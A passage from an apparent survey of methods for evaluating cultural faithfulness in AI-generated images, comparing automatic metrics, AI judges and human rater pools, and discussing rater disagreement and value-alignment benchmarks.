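| A perfect metric with the mean of three raters | 0.80 | 39% |

These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that personal variation is random, and it strictly applies to ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. But metrics do sometimes agree with human raters more than the raters agree with one another. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025), a study of images of social activities, reports a correlation of 0.42 between an automatic score for wrong details and human ratings for countries in the Global North, where the correlation between human raters was 0.38.

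Raters also sometimes disagree about severity rather than culture. Two Polish raters objected that the dumplings in a picture were not proper pierogi, but one gave the image 0 and the other 0.5. A metric that detected this error could match both comments but at most one of the scores. In other cases, raters may have no shared judgement for a metric to capture. *Jury Duty* (2026) found that groups of raters from different cultures agreed on what images showed but not on how to evaluate it (r = −0.12).

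How much a weak correlation matters depends on how a team uses the metric. A metric with a correlation of 0.31 is too unreliable to judge whether a single picture of a dinner is acceptable. It might still work for comparing two image models over thousands of pictures, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average. Systematic errors don't, so a metric that consistently gives caricatures higher scores would rank the wrong model first, however many pictures were used.

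### Why similarity can reward caricature

Indonesian children play a variant of rock-paper-scissors called "elephant, ant, man". Malakouti and colleagues show that CLIPScore rates a picture of this game with real elephants in it higher than a more faithful one. Because the prompt mentions an elephant and the picture shows one, their embeddings are close. CLIP-like models often treat a sentence as little more than a bag of words, and the score does not penalise objects that don't belong in the scene.

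Country names probably have a similar effect. If many web photographs captioned "Iran" show mosques, then adding a minaret to a picture of a family dinner could make the automatic score treat it as more similar to a prompt that mentions Iran. Consistent with this, Malakouti and colleagues found that as exaggeration increased, image-text scores rose and human ratings of faithfulness fell.

Checking a similarity score against another model may not reveal this problem. *When Cultures Move* (2026), a study of generated video, calls CLIP a useful proxy because its scores for people, actions and locations correlated with a VLM's ratings at 0.40 to 0.71. For overall relevance to a country, the correlation was near zero. Even the higher correlations show only that the two models agree, and both may give higher scores when minarets appear.

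### CULTIVate and the FAITH score

Malakouti and colleagues built a benchmark, CULTIVate, and a metric that penalises wrong and exaggerated details. CULTIVate covers 576 dances, greetings, games, meals, funerals and other activities in 16 countries. The team generated more than 19,000 images with six text-to-image models.

For each activity, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash list details that an image might show, up to ten for each of five aspects: background, clothing, objects, interactions and spatial layout. GPT-4o then removes duplicates and errors. A smaller VLM, usually InternVL3, describes the generated image under the same five headings without judging it. A program compares the two lists and counts two details as a match if their text embeddings are similar enough.

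The metric has three parts:

ALIGN = expected details found in the image / all expected details

HAL = details in the image that match no expected detail / all details in the image

EXAG = the largest amount by which the image exceeds real photographs on any stereotype, or 0 if it exceeds them on none

FAITH = (ALIGN + (1 − HAL) + (1 − EXAG)) / 3

A language model supplies the list of stereotypes for EXAG, such as giant domes and minarets for Iran. VQAScore then measures how strongly each stereotype appears in the generated image and in photographs from the web.

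For example, a prompt might ask for a family eating at home in Iran. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a single list of details instead of averaging over five lists. The expected details are people sitting on the floor, a cloth spread on the floor, a platter of rice, flatbread and fresh herbs. The VLM detects people sitting on the floor, a platter of rice, flatbread, and minarets outside the window.

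- ALIGN is 3/5 = 0.60, because the cloth and herbs are missing.
- HAL is 1/4 = 0.25, because of the minarets.
- EXAG is 0.20 if the image scores 0.50 for minarets, real photographs average 0.30, and no other stereotype has a larger excess.
- FAITH is (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.72.

Adding the cloth would raise FAITH to 0.80, while removing the minarets instead would raise it to 0.87 if no other stereotype is exaggerated. An Iranian might well consider the missing cloth the worse fault, but the formula gives equal weight to its three parts and to every expected detail.

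ALIGN also penalises an image for showing only one valid version of a scene. The lists are meant to cover different versions of an activity, such as an Iranian family eating at a table or on the floor. A single picture can't easily show both, so even a perfect one would score below 1. This may be one reason no model averaged more than 0.40 on ALIGN.

### FAITH compared with direct ratings

The human study covered 11 of the 16 countries and collected 796 ratings, two for each image. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the raters' judgements of faithfulness.

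| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | −0.08 |
| VQAScore | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
| InternVL3 rating the image directly | 0.20 |
| VIEScore with GPT-4o | 0.35 |
| FAITH with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.42 |
| FAITH with InternVL3 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o rating the image directly | 0.48 |
| Another human rater | 0.58 |

FAITH raises the correlation for InternVL3 from 0.20 to 0.47, and the paper reports this difference of 0.27 as a 27% higher correlation. The gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is larger, from 0.10 to 0.42.

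But GPT-4o did just as well when simply asked the same questions as the human raters. With about 400 images, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so 0.47 and 0.48 are indistinguishable. GPT-4o also helped write the reference lists and made the final selection. The results therefore suggest that FAITH lets a small model use a large model's cultural knowledge, which is useful for a team that needs to keep scoring costs low, but not that breaking a picture into details produces better judgements than a strong model can make directly.

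Penalising errors and stereotypes also helps only modestly. ALIGN alone reached 0.41 with InternVL3, adding HAL raised this to 0.44, and adding EXAG raised it to 0.47. FAITH is useful in practice because it identifies the details behind a score. In a few examples, Malakouti and colleagues used this feedback to have an image editor remove the elephants and tone down excessive batik clothing.

For EXAG's reference photographs, the team collected 20 candidates per prompt and kept the five with the highest CLIPScore. If CLIPScore is higher for stereotyped pictures, the photographs will be more stereotyped than everyday life, and EXAG will be too lenient.

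### The gap between Global North and Global South

All six image models scored higher for the five countries of the Global North (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States) than for the other eleven. The gap in FAITH was 0.04 or 0.05 for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, scored 0.61 for the North and 0.57 for the South. China was an exception among the southern countries and did well.

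The direction of this gap is probably right, because human raters also judged the northern images more faithful. Its size is less certain, because language models wrote the reference lists and may cover some countries less thoroughly. If a list for Nigeria omits more correct details than one for France, a faithful Nigerian image that includes those details will get a worse HAL score.

Human checks partly address this concern. Raters in seven countries judged an average of 90% of the listed details correct. The figure was lowest in Iran (85%) and was 91% to 92% in Nigeria, India and the United States. Omissions are harder to check. Only 26 of 378 raters reported a missing detail, but people reading a plausible list may not think of what it lacks.

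Johnson and colleagues found such omissions when they compared criteria written by GPT-4o with criteria from community workshops. GPT-4o's list for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. Its list for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. The two lists largely agreed for the Kasavu saree from Kerala. References written by language models therefore seem most reliable for things that are well documented.

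Better criteria don't guarantee accurate scoring. When GPT-4o applied the community's criteria to 50 images of each of six artefacts, its verdict matched a human's for 78% to 88% of the images. But the human rejected most of the images, so a judge that rejected every image would have matched the human at least as often as GPT-4o for five of the six artefacts. For the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, the human rejected all 50 images and GPT-4o accepted 17%.

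### Scores that stay flat while images get worse

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025), known as the ECB study, tested whether metrics detect a decline in quality. Five image-editing models received a picture and an instruction to make it represent something in a particular country, such as traditional food in Korea, then repeated the edit four times on their own output. Seventeen raters from China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States judged only images of their own country.

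After five edits, CLIPScore had risen by an average of 0.7%, which would suggest that the edits were harmless, but human ratings had usually fallen sharply. For Nigerian images edited with HiDream, CLIPScore rose by 2.2% while the human score fell by 70%, to 1.23 out of 5.

Much of the decline that the study calls cultural erosion may be ordinary visual damage. The human score averages ratings for image quality and cultural representation. It correlated at 0.78 with an automatic aesthetic score that isn't designed to assess culture, and at only 0.42 with CLIPScore. Reporting the two human ratings separately would show how much of the decline was cultural.

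The researchers also built a metric that retrieves Wikipedia text about the subject. A small language model writes yes-or-no questions from the text, and a VLM answers them. Given the original image and three edited versions, the metric's choice reportedly matched people's choice of the best image 73.8% of the time and of the worst 83.7% of the time.

The agreement rates in the appendix are less favourable. For individual models and countries, they range from 25% to 77% for the best image and from 37% to 95% for the worst, with simple averages of about 48% and 67%. These tables may count only cases involving the original image or the last edit, which could explain part of the difference. Because repeated editing damaged most pictures, a rule that always preferred the original to the fifth edit could also do well on this task without any cultural knowledge.

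ECB's finding about cultural defaults also depends on automatic measures. Prompts that named no country produced images very similar to those for the United States, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of images. The images for China and Korea were almost as similar to each other. But the score is computed from CLIP embeddings, so the China and Korea images may score as similar partly because CLIP cannot tell them apart.

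### Looking up the object first

In *CAIRE*, Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025) also use retrieval, but to measure how relevant an image is to a given culture. The user supplies the culture labels, which can be countries, religions or cities. CAIRE finds the 20 entries most similar to the image in a database of about 6 million. From these, it chooses the entry whose name best fits the image and gives the matching Wikipedia article to a model, usually along with the image. The model then rates the image's relevance to each label separately, from 1 to 5, so a picture of glazed tiles can score high for both Portugal and Morocco.

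Retrieval helped most with obscure objects. On 68 rare items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 score of 41.0 when it rated the image alone and 65.5 with the Wikipedia article. A text-only version of Qwen did slightly better, at 68.9, without seeing the image, so most of the gain comes from identifying the object and reading about it. GPT-4o supplied the items and the correct labels, and the researchers confirmed them against Wikipedia, the same source CAIRE consults.

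For everyday subjects such as breakfasts and weddings, the researchers compared the ratings with those of 200 people from ten countries:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the image alone | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| With CAIRE | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The improvement is small, and uneven for generated images. Correlations rose for five countries, most for Russia (0.33 to 0.56), and fell for the other five, including Nigeria (0.61 to 0.55) and Indonesia (0.60 to 0.53). These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.31 from CulturalFrames, because averaging ratings within each country removes some personal variation.

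An image can also be relevant to a culture without depicting it faithfully. A dinner scene full of minarets and calligraphy would be highly relevant to Iran, and CAIRE has no step that penalises exaggeration. It may also overlook errors in generated objects. If an image model draws a coffee pot that only roughly resembles a jebena, the search may still return the article on the jebena, and CAIRE would then rate the picture as relevant to Ethiopia because real jebenas come from there.

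### A model trained on cultural preferences

Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a metric directly on the ratings in CulturalFrames. The metric is a reward model, which gives a single score that developers can use to train other models. It is a small VLM with a fixed instruction to look for authentic customs and penalise stereotypes. They trained it on pairs of images for the same prompt, using the preference formula given earlier, and added a component that lets it return to image details before it produces a score.

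| Metric | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.5% |
| VQAScore | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% |
| PickScore | 68.0% |
| CLIPScore | 52.6% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The new model also takes only 0.21 seconds per image, compared with 2.82 for VQAScore.

Two features of the test favour the new model. The model was trained on 70% of the 3,323 pairs and tested on another 15%, while its rivals were not trained on this data. The researchers had also removed about 9% of the pairs because people's scores were too close, and those would have been the hardest cases. Chang and Chen acknowledge both points. With about 500 test pairs, the margin of error is around 3 points, so the lead over VQAScore is probably real on this dataset.

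The metric may have learned to recognise GPT-Image's style rather than to judge cultural content. GPT-Image had the best fit to the prompt in every country, so a metric that favoured its style would rank many pairs correctly without using any information about Hindu weddings or Brazilian stews. Training on three of the image generators and testing on the fourth would help to rule this out.

The rankings of older metrics also change between studies. VQAScore beat GPT-4o here, but in the study of social activities it reached only 0.14, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. A metric's success on one cultural dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

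### Choosing which image to return

Some systems generate several images and use a model to choose which one the user sees. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) measured how much users gain from this, using 300 CulturalFrames prompts with three or four images each. Human ratings for fit to the prompt averaged 0.730 for a randomly chosen image and 0.929 for the best image in each set. The images chosen by Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, averaged 0.770, only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

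The model chose the first image in 49% of cases, compared with 28% expected by chance, and changing the order of the images changed its choice for 60% of prompts. For one prompt about a Chilean family lunch, the chosen image had a human rating of 0, 0.50 or 0.83, depending only on the order.

Asking the judge three times with the images in different orders and taking a majority vote raised the gain over random choice from 0.039 to 0.065. Acting only when all three choices agreed raised it to 0.141, but left 60% of prompts without an answer. A larger model with 8 billion parameters had almost no preference for the first image, and the same filter mostly discarded its good choices. A safeguard that works for one judge therefore needs retesting with another.

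Choosing the image with the highest CLIP similarity worked better than the 4-billion-parameter judge, though not as well as the larger one. This is hard to reconcile with Chang and Chen's finding that CLIPScore was barely better than chance on the same dataset. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP, and they selected their images differently.

### Testing on unfamiliar cultures

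A general metric has to work for cultures that its developers never considered. The table shows how far each test goes towards establishing this.

| Metric | What its developers fitted or chose | Where people's ratings tested it | Test on new cultures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward and VIEScore | General training or instructions, with no focus on culture | Ten CulturalFrames countries | Yes, since neither was tuned to these countries |
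| FAITH | Matching threshold, set with photographs from CULTIVate's countries | 11 of the same 16 countries | No |
| ECB's metric | No training of its own; uses Wikipedia | Six countries | Partly, but all six were part of the study's design |
| CAIRE | Search settings; uses a fixed database | Ten countries | Partly, since it needs no training for each country |
| Chang and Chen's model | Trained on pairs from ten countries | Other pairs from the same ten | No |

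CAIRE's rare items extend well beyond its ten countries, to Indonesian cities and Bronze Age civilisations, but every item had to have a Wikipedia article. The test therefore can't show how the method handles customs that Wikipedia doesn't cover. FAITH has a similar limit, because a language model can list the details to expect only for customs it has learned about.

Chang and Chen could test their model on new cultures with the data they already have by training it on nine countries, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this for each country. If accuracy on Iranian pairs stayed near 83% without any Iranian training data, the model would have learned something general about how images fail. If accuracy fell to VQAScore's level, a team working on a country outside the ten would have little reason other than speed to choose the model over VQAScore.

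## Whose judgement counts: disagreement among raters and AI judges

Teams that validate an automatic score against human ratings usually average the ratings and treat the average as the right answer. This assumes that there is one right answer and that raters who disagree with it are wrong. In CulturalFrames, agreement among raters on how well an image fit its prompt was only 0.32, so this assumption implies that many of them were wrong.

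Raters can disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five sources of rating problems, based on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers. The examples below apply them to the question "Does this picture show an Iranian family dinner?"

| Source | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired rater clicks "yes" without looking | Retrain the rater or give feedback |
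| Ambiguity | The instructions don't mention restaurant meals | Improve the instructions |
| Impossibility | The picture is too dark to show the food | Remove or reprocess the picture |
| Subjectivity | One rater thinks a family dinner needs a sofreh and another doesn't | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Identity | The rater has never lived among Iranians | Choose different raters |

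Instructions meant to reduce subjectivity can do harm. Telling raters to reject every image of an Iranian dinner without a sofreh would raise agreement, but only by imposing one side's view. Harvey and colleagues point out that agreement can also come from a shared mistake. For example, five people who know Iran only from films might all approve of an image with a minaret outside the window.

Asking a rater the same question twice helps separate random error from settled opinion. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that did, out of more than 80,000 in a large archive of language research. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite evidence that raters contradict themselves about 25% of the time. If two raters with identical views were both this inconsistent, they would also contradict each other about 25% of the time. Only disagreement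 above that rate suggests that they hold different views.

Another approach is to ask raters to explain their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), raters did this for pairs of sentences and then judged whether each explanation was valid. A label with a valid explanation counts as a legitimate alternative, even if most raters chose a different one.

Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect differences between groups, but Xu and Jurgens warn that a group's average doesn't reliably predict what an individual member will say. They cite a study in which people's moral values affected their judgements of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did.

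### Raters in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia

Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether people in different regions judge the same images differently. They collected more than 65,000 annotations of images of bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some images were photographs from GeoDE and others came from two early image models. Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia each had a pool of 15 to 25 annotators, and one person from each pool judged each item.

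The raters differed on all three of the main criteria:

- **Representation:** People were more likely than outsiders to accept real photographs from their own region as typical of it. Outsiders more often accepted stereotypes, such as rural scenes with rudimentary buildings for Africa, or meat and potatoes for Europe.
- **Appeal:** Raters agreed less about which of two images was more appealing than about which looked more like a reference image. They agreed least about the appeal of images of Europe.
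- **Consistency:** Even whether an object was present could be disputed. Raters in Southeast Asia rejected some generated "storefronts in Southeast Asia" that outsiders accepted.

Comments from 23 raters help explain the results for representation. One rater in Southeast Asia looked for "classy or elegant" places when judging whether a background was European. Others searched Google for pictures, so their ratings partly reflect how a region appears online.

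Hall and colleagues advise against majority votes. In their study, each image has one local rater and two outsiders, so two outsiders who share a stereotype would always outvote the local rater.

Each image had only one rater per region, so a disagreement over a single image could be regional or personal. The averages are more informative, but each relies on at most 25 people to represent a whole continent or subcontinent. Raters sometimes disagreed even about real photographs of cooking pots from their own region.

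### Safety ratings by age, gender and ethnicity

A larger pool of raters makes it easier to separate group differences from individual ones. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes the DIVE dataset, which has 637 raters in 30 groups that combine two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 pairs of prompts and images from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to make image models produce harmful pictures. They scored how harmful each pair was on a five-point scale, once for themselves and once for other people.

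Agreement across all raters was only 0.24. The table shows roughly how likely a rater from the first group was to give a higher score than one from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z and Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The differences are statistically clear but small, so a rater's group is a poor guide to any single rating. Combining attributes such as race and age reveals larger differences. Rastogi and colleagues divide the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else. This ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole and 1.39 for Gen Z Black raters. Even a ratio of 1.39 leaves much disagreement within the group. If its members' agreement with outsiders were 0.24, their agreement with one another would be only about 0.33.

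Small differences can still change decisions. The researchers simulated panels of five raters, a realistic size for safety testing. Of the 450 images involving bias, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of everyone else would probably pass.

The experts and the diverse raters differed most about bias. The five experts, all trained in safety policy, had already judged every pair and rated 24% unsafe by majority vote. They and two automatic safety classifiers all rated 68% of the bias images safe, compared with 38% of the sexually explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. The diverse raters found many of those bias images harmful. For violence, the experts sometimes flagged images that the diverse raters considered safe.

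*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, an earlier paper by Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), reports that 25% of images were rated safe by most experts but unsafe by the diverse raters. It apparently uses the same ratings as DIVE, so it is not independent confirmation.

The 25% figure probably exaggerates how much experts miss in ordinary use. The sample over-represented images on which the experts were split or had overruled a submitter who called the image unsafe. In the full collection, a majority of experts called about 53% of images unsafe, more than twice the share in the sample. The comparison also used the higher of each diverse rater's two scores, so a rater who thought an image might bother others, but was not personally bothered by it, counted as seeing harm. The experts' backgrounds are unknown, so the gap could come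 from their training or from who they are.

Rastogi and colleagues also asked a small Gemma model to rate the images as a member of each group would. Adding demographic details to the prompt raised the correlation between the model's ratings and the group's from about 0.02 to 0.23. The gain was similar for every group, so the longer prompt may have just made the model better at the task. A fairer test would check whether the model's ratings when prompted as a Black woman match Black women's ratings better than White men's.

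Research on text gives further reason for caution. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 23 models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Demographic prompts moved models closer to some groups and further from others, especially minorities, but the average results did not show this. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about estimating a group's average judgement, which is easier than imitating its individual members.

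### Two pools of raters and six AI judges

VOIR DIRE, the benchmark introduced in *Jury Duty*, tests whose judgement an AI judge reproduces. Its 626 items are split evenly between American and mainland Chinese content. Each American item has a Chinese counterpart, such as a celebratory meal in each country, and both come with the same question. The items cover food and drink, fashion and people, and architecture and symbols. Gemini 3 Pro Image generated all the images with matched settings, so that lighting or composition would not explain a difference in ratings.

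Answering the questions requires judgements, such as how good a meal looks. Many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in China associate it with fresh, reliable meals. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters scored every item from 1 to 5 and placed it on a scale from Chinese to American.

Raters within each pool agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two pools' average ratings correlated at −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on a typical item, and by 2.89 points for Chinese food. Both pools placed the images firmly on the same side of the cultural scale, so they recognised what the images showed but disagreed about its merits.

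The six judges were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from American developers, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. Each rated every item under ten prompts, which varied the language and whether the judge should answer as an American or a Chinese person.

*Jury Duty* identifies two faults in the models' ratings. The first is that the models rarely give low scores. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of ratings were 1 or 2. Even on the 213 items that the Americans rated 2 or lower on average, the models gave a 1 or 2 only 10% to 24% of the time.

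The second fault is a lean towards one pool. The table shows the judges' average distance from each pool's ratings, in points.

| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The judges were slightly closer to the American raters on American images and much closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese images. All six showed this pattern on the Chinese images, wherever their developers were based. Combining several judges into a "jury", as *A Progressive Evaluation Framework for Multicultural Analysis of Story Visualization* (2025) does to reduce individual bias, would therefore not remove it.

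The first fault may explain much of the second. Suppose American raters give a Chinese snack a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4. A judge that gives every picture a 4, whatever it shows, will match the Chinese raters exactly. The published averages imply that each pool rated images of its own culture higher than the other pool did, and in both cases the judges' scores were closer to the higher ratings.

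### Why personas and examples did not help enough

Telling a model to answer as an American moved its ratings only slightly toward those of American raters. On the items that Americans disliked, even the most effective American persona raised the share of low scores to only 22–27%. On Chinese images, five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese raters under every persona. A persona can change which culture's taste a model's ratings follow, but it doesn't make the model score dishes as low as an American would.

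To supply that information, the researchers added five rated images to the prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5. On Chinese images, the share of 1s and 2s stayed the same or fell slightly, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The lean towards the Chinese raters also grew. Replacing examples rated by Americans with examples rated by the Chinese pool made almost no difference, so the models apparently learned little about either pool's taste. Five images may be too few to convey that taste.

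*Jury Duty* treats the lean that remains when the judge is given an American persona as evidence of a separate cultural default. This is plausible but not established, because the persona only partly corrected the judge's tendency to avoid low scores, which could still be causing the lean. Testing the judge on Chinese images that Americans rated higher than Chinese raters did would separate the two explanations, because a judge that merely avoided low scores would then be closer to the American ratings.

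The benchmark has other limits:

- **Ten raters:** All were 24 to 30 years old, familiar with both cultures and recruited through university-affiliated groups. High agreement among five similar people doesn't show that five other Americans would agree with them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the ideal number of raters for one safety dataset rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis allowed for raters' individual habits.
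- **Generated images:** The researchers repeated the test with 60 real photographs. The pools' ratings were again almost unrelated (0.06), and the judges' pattern persisted. They leaned towards the Chinese raters by 0.18 points on Chinese photographs and towards the Americans by 0.39 on American ones.
- **Selected items:** The researchers looked for questions likely to divide the pools, so −0.12 is not an estimate of how often Americans and Chinese people disagree. Even so, both pools gave high scores to 227 items and low scores to 39.

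The judges also date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models may use the scale differently.

### Averaging two opposed pools

In an invented example, a team merges a pool of five raters from villages near Isfahan with a pool of five from flats in Tehran. The raters score how inviting the dinners in two generated images look.

| Picture | Village raters | Tehran raters | Average of all ten |
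|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner on the floor | 5, 5, 4, 5, 4 (mean 4.6) | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 (mean 1.6) | 3.1 |
| Dinner at a table | 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 (mean 1.8) | 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 (mean 4.4) | 3.1 |

Every rater strongly prefers one of the two dinners, and nobody gave either picture a 3. But both pictures average 3.1, which makes the dinners look equally and mildly inviting.

Scoring AI judges against the average rating also favours a judge that matches neither pool of raters. An AI judge that gave both pictures a 3 would be within 0.1 points of the averages but 1.2 to 1.6 points from each pool. A judge that predicted the village raters perfectly would look much worse, because it would miss the averages by 1.5 and 1.3 points.

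Comparing a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other can mislead in a similar way. In *Jury Duty*, the best model agreed with one pool of raters more than the two pools agreed with each other. It exceeded human agreement by that standard only because its judgements aligned with those of one pool.

### The case for thick evaluations

Separate averages would show the split between Tehran and the villages but not the reasons for it. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that evaluators need those reasons. They borrow the term "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records only that an eye closed, while a thick one explains whether the wink was a joke, a flirtation or a signal.

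Their study involved 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts about their own lives, commented on the resulting images alone, and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined. Participants used five criteria:

- **Incorrectness:** Images got Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower wrong.
- **Missingness:** Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach.
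- **Specificity:** A sari might suit one part of India but not the region in the prompt.
- **Coherence:** A picture of the Sinhalese new year combined Tamil clothes with Chinese-looking lanterns.
- **Connotation:** In pictures of Pakistan, every man had a beard, which participants associated with Western stereotypes.

A rating scale can capture the objection about the Lotus Tower, but it would miss many of the others. One participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at a press club, because women go there to protest. Nothing in the picture was physically impossible, and an outsider would probably have approved it.

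Participants in the discussions also disagreed about what pictures should do. Some Pakistani participants wanted pictures to show women in Western clothes so that the country would look modern, while another thought traditional clothes represented more women. A Kashmiri participant said adding hijabs might count as diversity elsewhere, but in Kashmir it only represented the majority. More raters would not settle such questions, because the participants disagreed about the goal rather than the facts.

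Insiders had gaps in their knowledge too. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described ten days of Nauroz celebrations with egg-breaking contests in Skardu, and another had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi. Discussion can fill such gaps, but it can also lead people to adopt the most confident speaker's view. Collecting individual comments first, as this study did, somewhat reduces that risk.

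The main objection to the workshops is practical. They took about 150 hours of participants' time and produced no score for comparing models. Repeating them for every new model in dozens of countries would be very expensive, and the results might depend on who attended. Qadri and colleagues accept that the method is hard to scale and do not claim that their findings apply elsewhere. They want the workshops to complement thin measures, which they consider suitable for subjects such as landmarks.

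One compromise is to hold occasional workshops to choose the criteria, then have larger groups rate images against them. Johnson and colleagues' community-written criteria work this way. Written criteria will miss some of what participants know, because participants often sensed that a picture was wrong but could explain it only as a "vibe".

### Choosing between the remedies

**Separate scores for each pool** are the simplest improvement, and *Jury Duty* recommends them for any culturally loaded test. They would show that a judge is 0.94 points from one pool and 1.83 from the other. They work best when people agree within pools and disagree between them, as in VOIR DIRE. In DIVE, where most disagreement is within groups, 30 separate averages would hide almost as much of it as a single average. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how they rate, which could find a split that grouping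 by nationality or age would miss.

**Reporting the full distribution** keeps every rating and doesn't require choosing groups in advance. The ten scores for the floor dinner would show two clusters, but readers could not tell who was in each cluster unless the team also published the raters' backgrounds. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the ethnicity of DIVE's raters but not that of the 379 CulturalFrames raters, so researchers could not use ethnicity to explain a split among, say, CulturalFrames' South African raters.

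Raters who judge only their own culture are the best choice for faithfulness, since outsiders are more likely to accept stereotypes. CulturalFrames uses such raters, while DIVE asks everyone about every kind of image. A team can check whether one national pool scores more strictly than another by having all the pools rate a few of the same images, chosen because people broadly agree about them. Hall and colleagues recommend keeping some outside raters as well, because a picture that outsiders find typical and locals don't is probably a stereotype.

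Even with these remedies, a team still has to decide what its product should do. A safety filter has to show or block an image even when half of one group finds it degrading and nearly everyone else finds it harmless. Before seeing the ratings, the team could decide, for example, that the people depicted have the final say on bias, and publish that rule with the scores. Users who disagree with the filter would then know whose judgement it follows.

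## Value alignment: measuring which values a model shows

Value alignment is agreement between the value judgements a model expresses and those of a specified group or standard. It differs from cultural knowledge because a model can describe a custom correctly and still judge it by another group's values. For example, a VLM might name the sofreh in the photograph from Isfahan, explain its use, and then advise the family to buy a table so that the children can eat "properly". The description would earn full marks in a knowledge test, but the advice probably wouldn't suit this family, though it would suit some families in Boston and perhaps some in Tehran.

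### Surveys, human rights and value theories

Many tests compare a model with a population's survey answers, usually from the World Values Survey. The survey's seventh wave covered random samples of adults in 66 countries between 2018 and 2023, according to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024). *ValueGround*, *Beyond Words* (2025) and *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) are three image-based tests that use it. Survey answers record what people think, whether or not it is right. If most respondents in a country said that men make better political leaders than women, a model aligned with that country would have to agree.

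Some papers measure a model's values against a standard that does not refer to a particular population. *MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes its standard from documents such as the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An early paper, *Assessment of Multimodal Large Language Models in Alignment with Human Values* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses the principle that an AI system should be helpful, honest and harmless.

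A value theory provides categories for describing values but doesn't specify which values a model should have. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, including conformity, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Hofstede compares countries on six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. *Value-Spectrum* (2024) uses categories like these to describe models' preferences. A model that ranks universalism above conformity has a value profile, but the ranking alone doesn't show that the model is aligned with any group. *RobotValues* (2026) likewise doesn't treat any choice as simply correct.

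| Test | What the model receives | What it does | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ValueGround* | A country, a question and pictures of two opposite answers | Picks the picture that fits the country | Country averages in the survey |
| *Beyond Words* | A survey question and an image that stands for a country | Answers the question | Survey answers |
| *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution* | A picture of a person in a setting such as a church | Describes the person's values | Survey items sorted by moral concern |
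| Zhao and colleagues | An image with text, from news or social media | Scores how far it supports or violates six values | Labels based on human rights documents |
| Shi, Wang and colleagues | An image, a question and three answers | Chooses an answer | Annotators' view of what is helpful, honest or harmless |
| *Value-Spectrum* | Social-media content | Expresses a preference | Categories from a value theory |
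| *RobotValues* | A household scene and several possible actions | Chooses an action | None |

Several of these tests reveal little about a model's own values. ValueGround tests whether a model knows what people in a country believe, which is closer to cultural knowledge. A model could answer every question about Nigeria correctly and still give advice that most Nigerians would reject. Zhao and colleagues' test requires a model to recognise values in a news item, but a model could do this without acting on those values.

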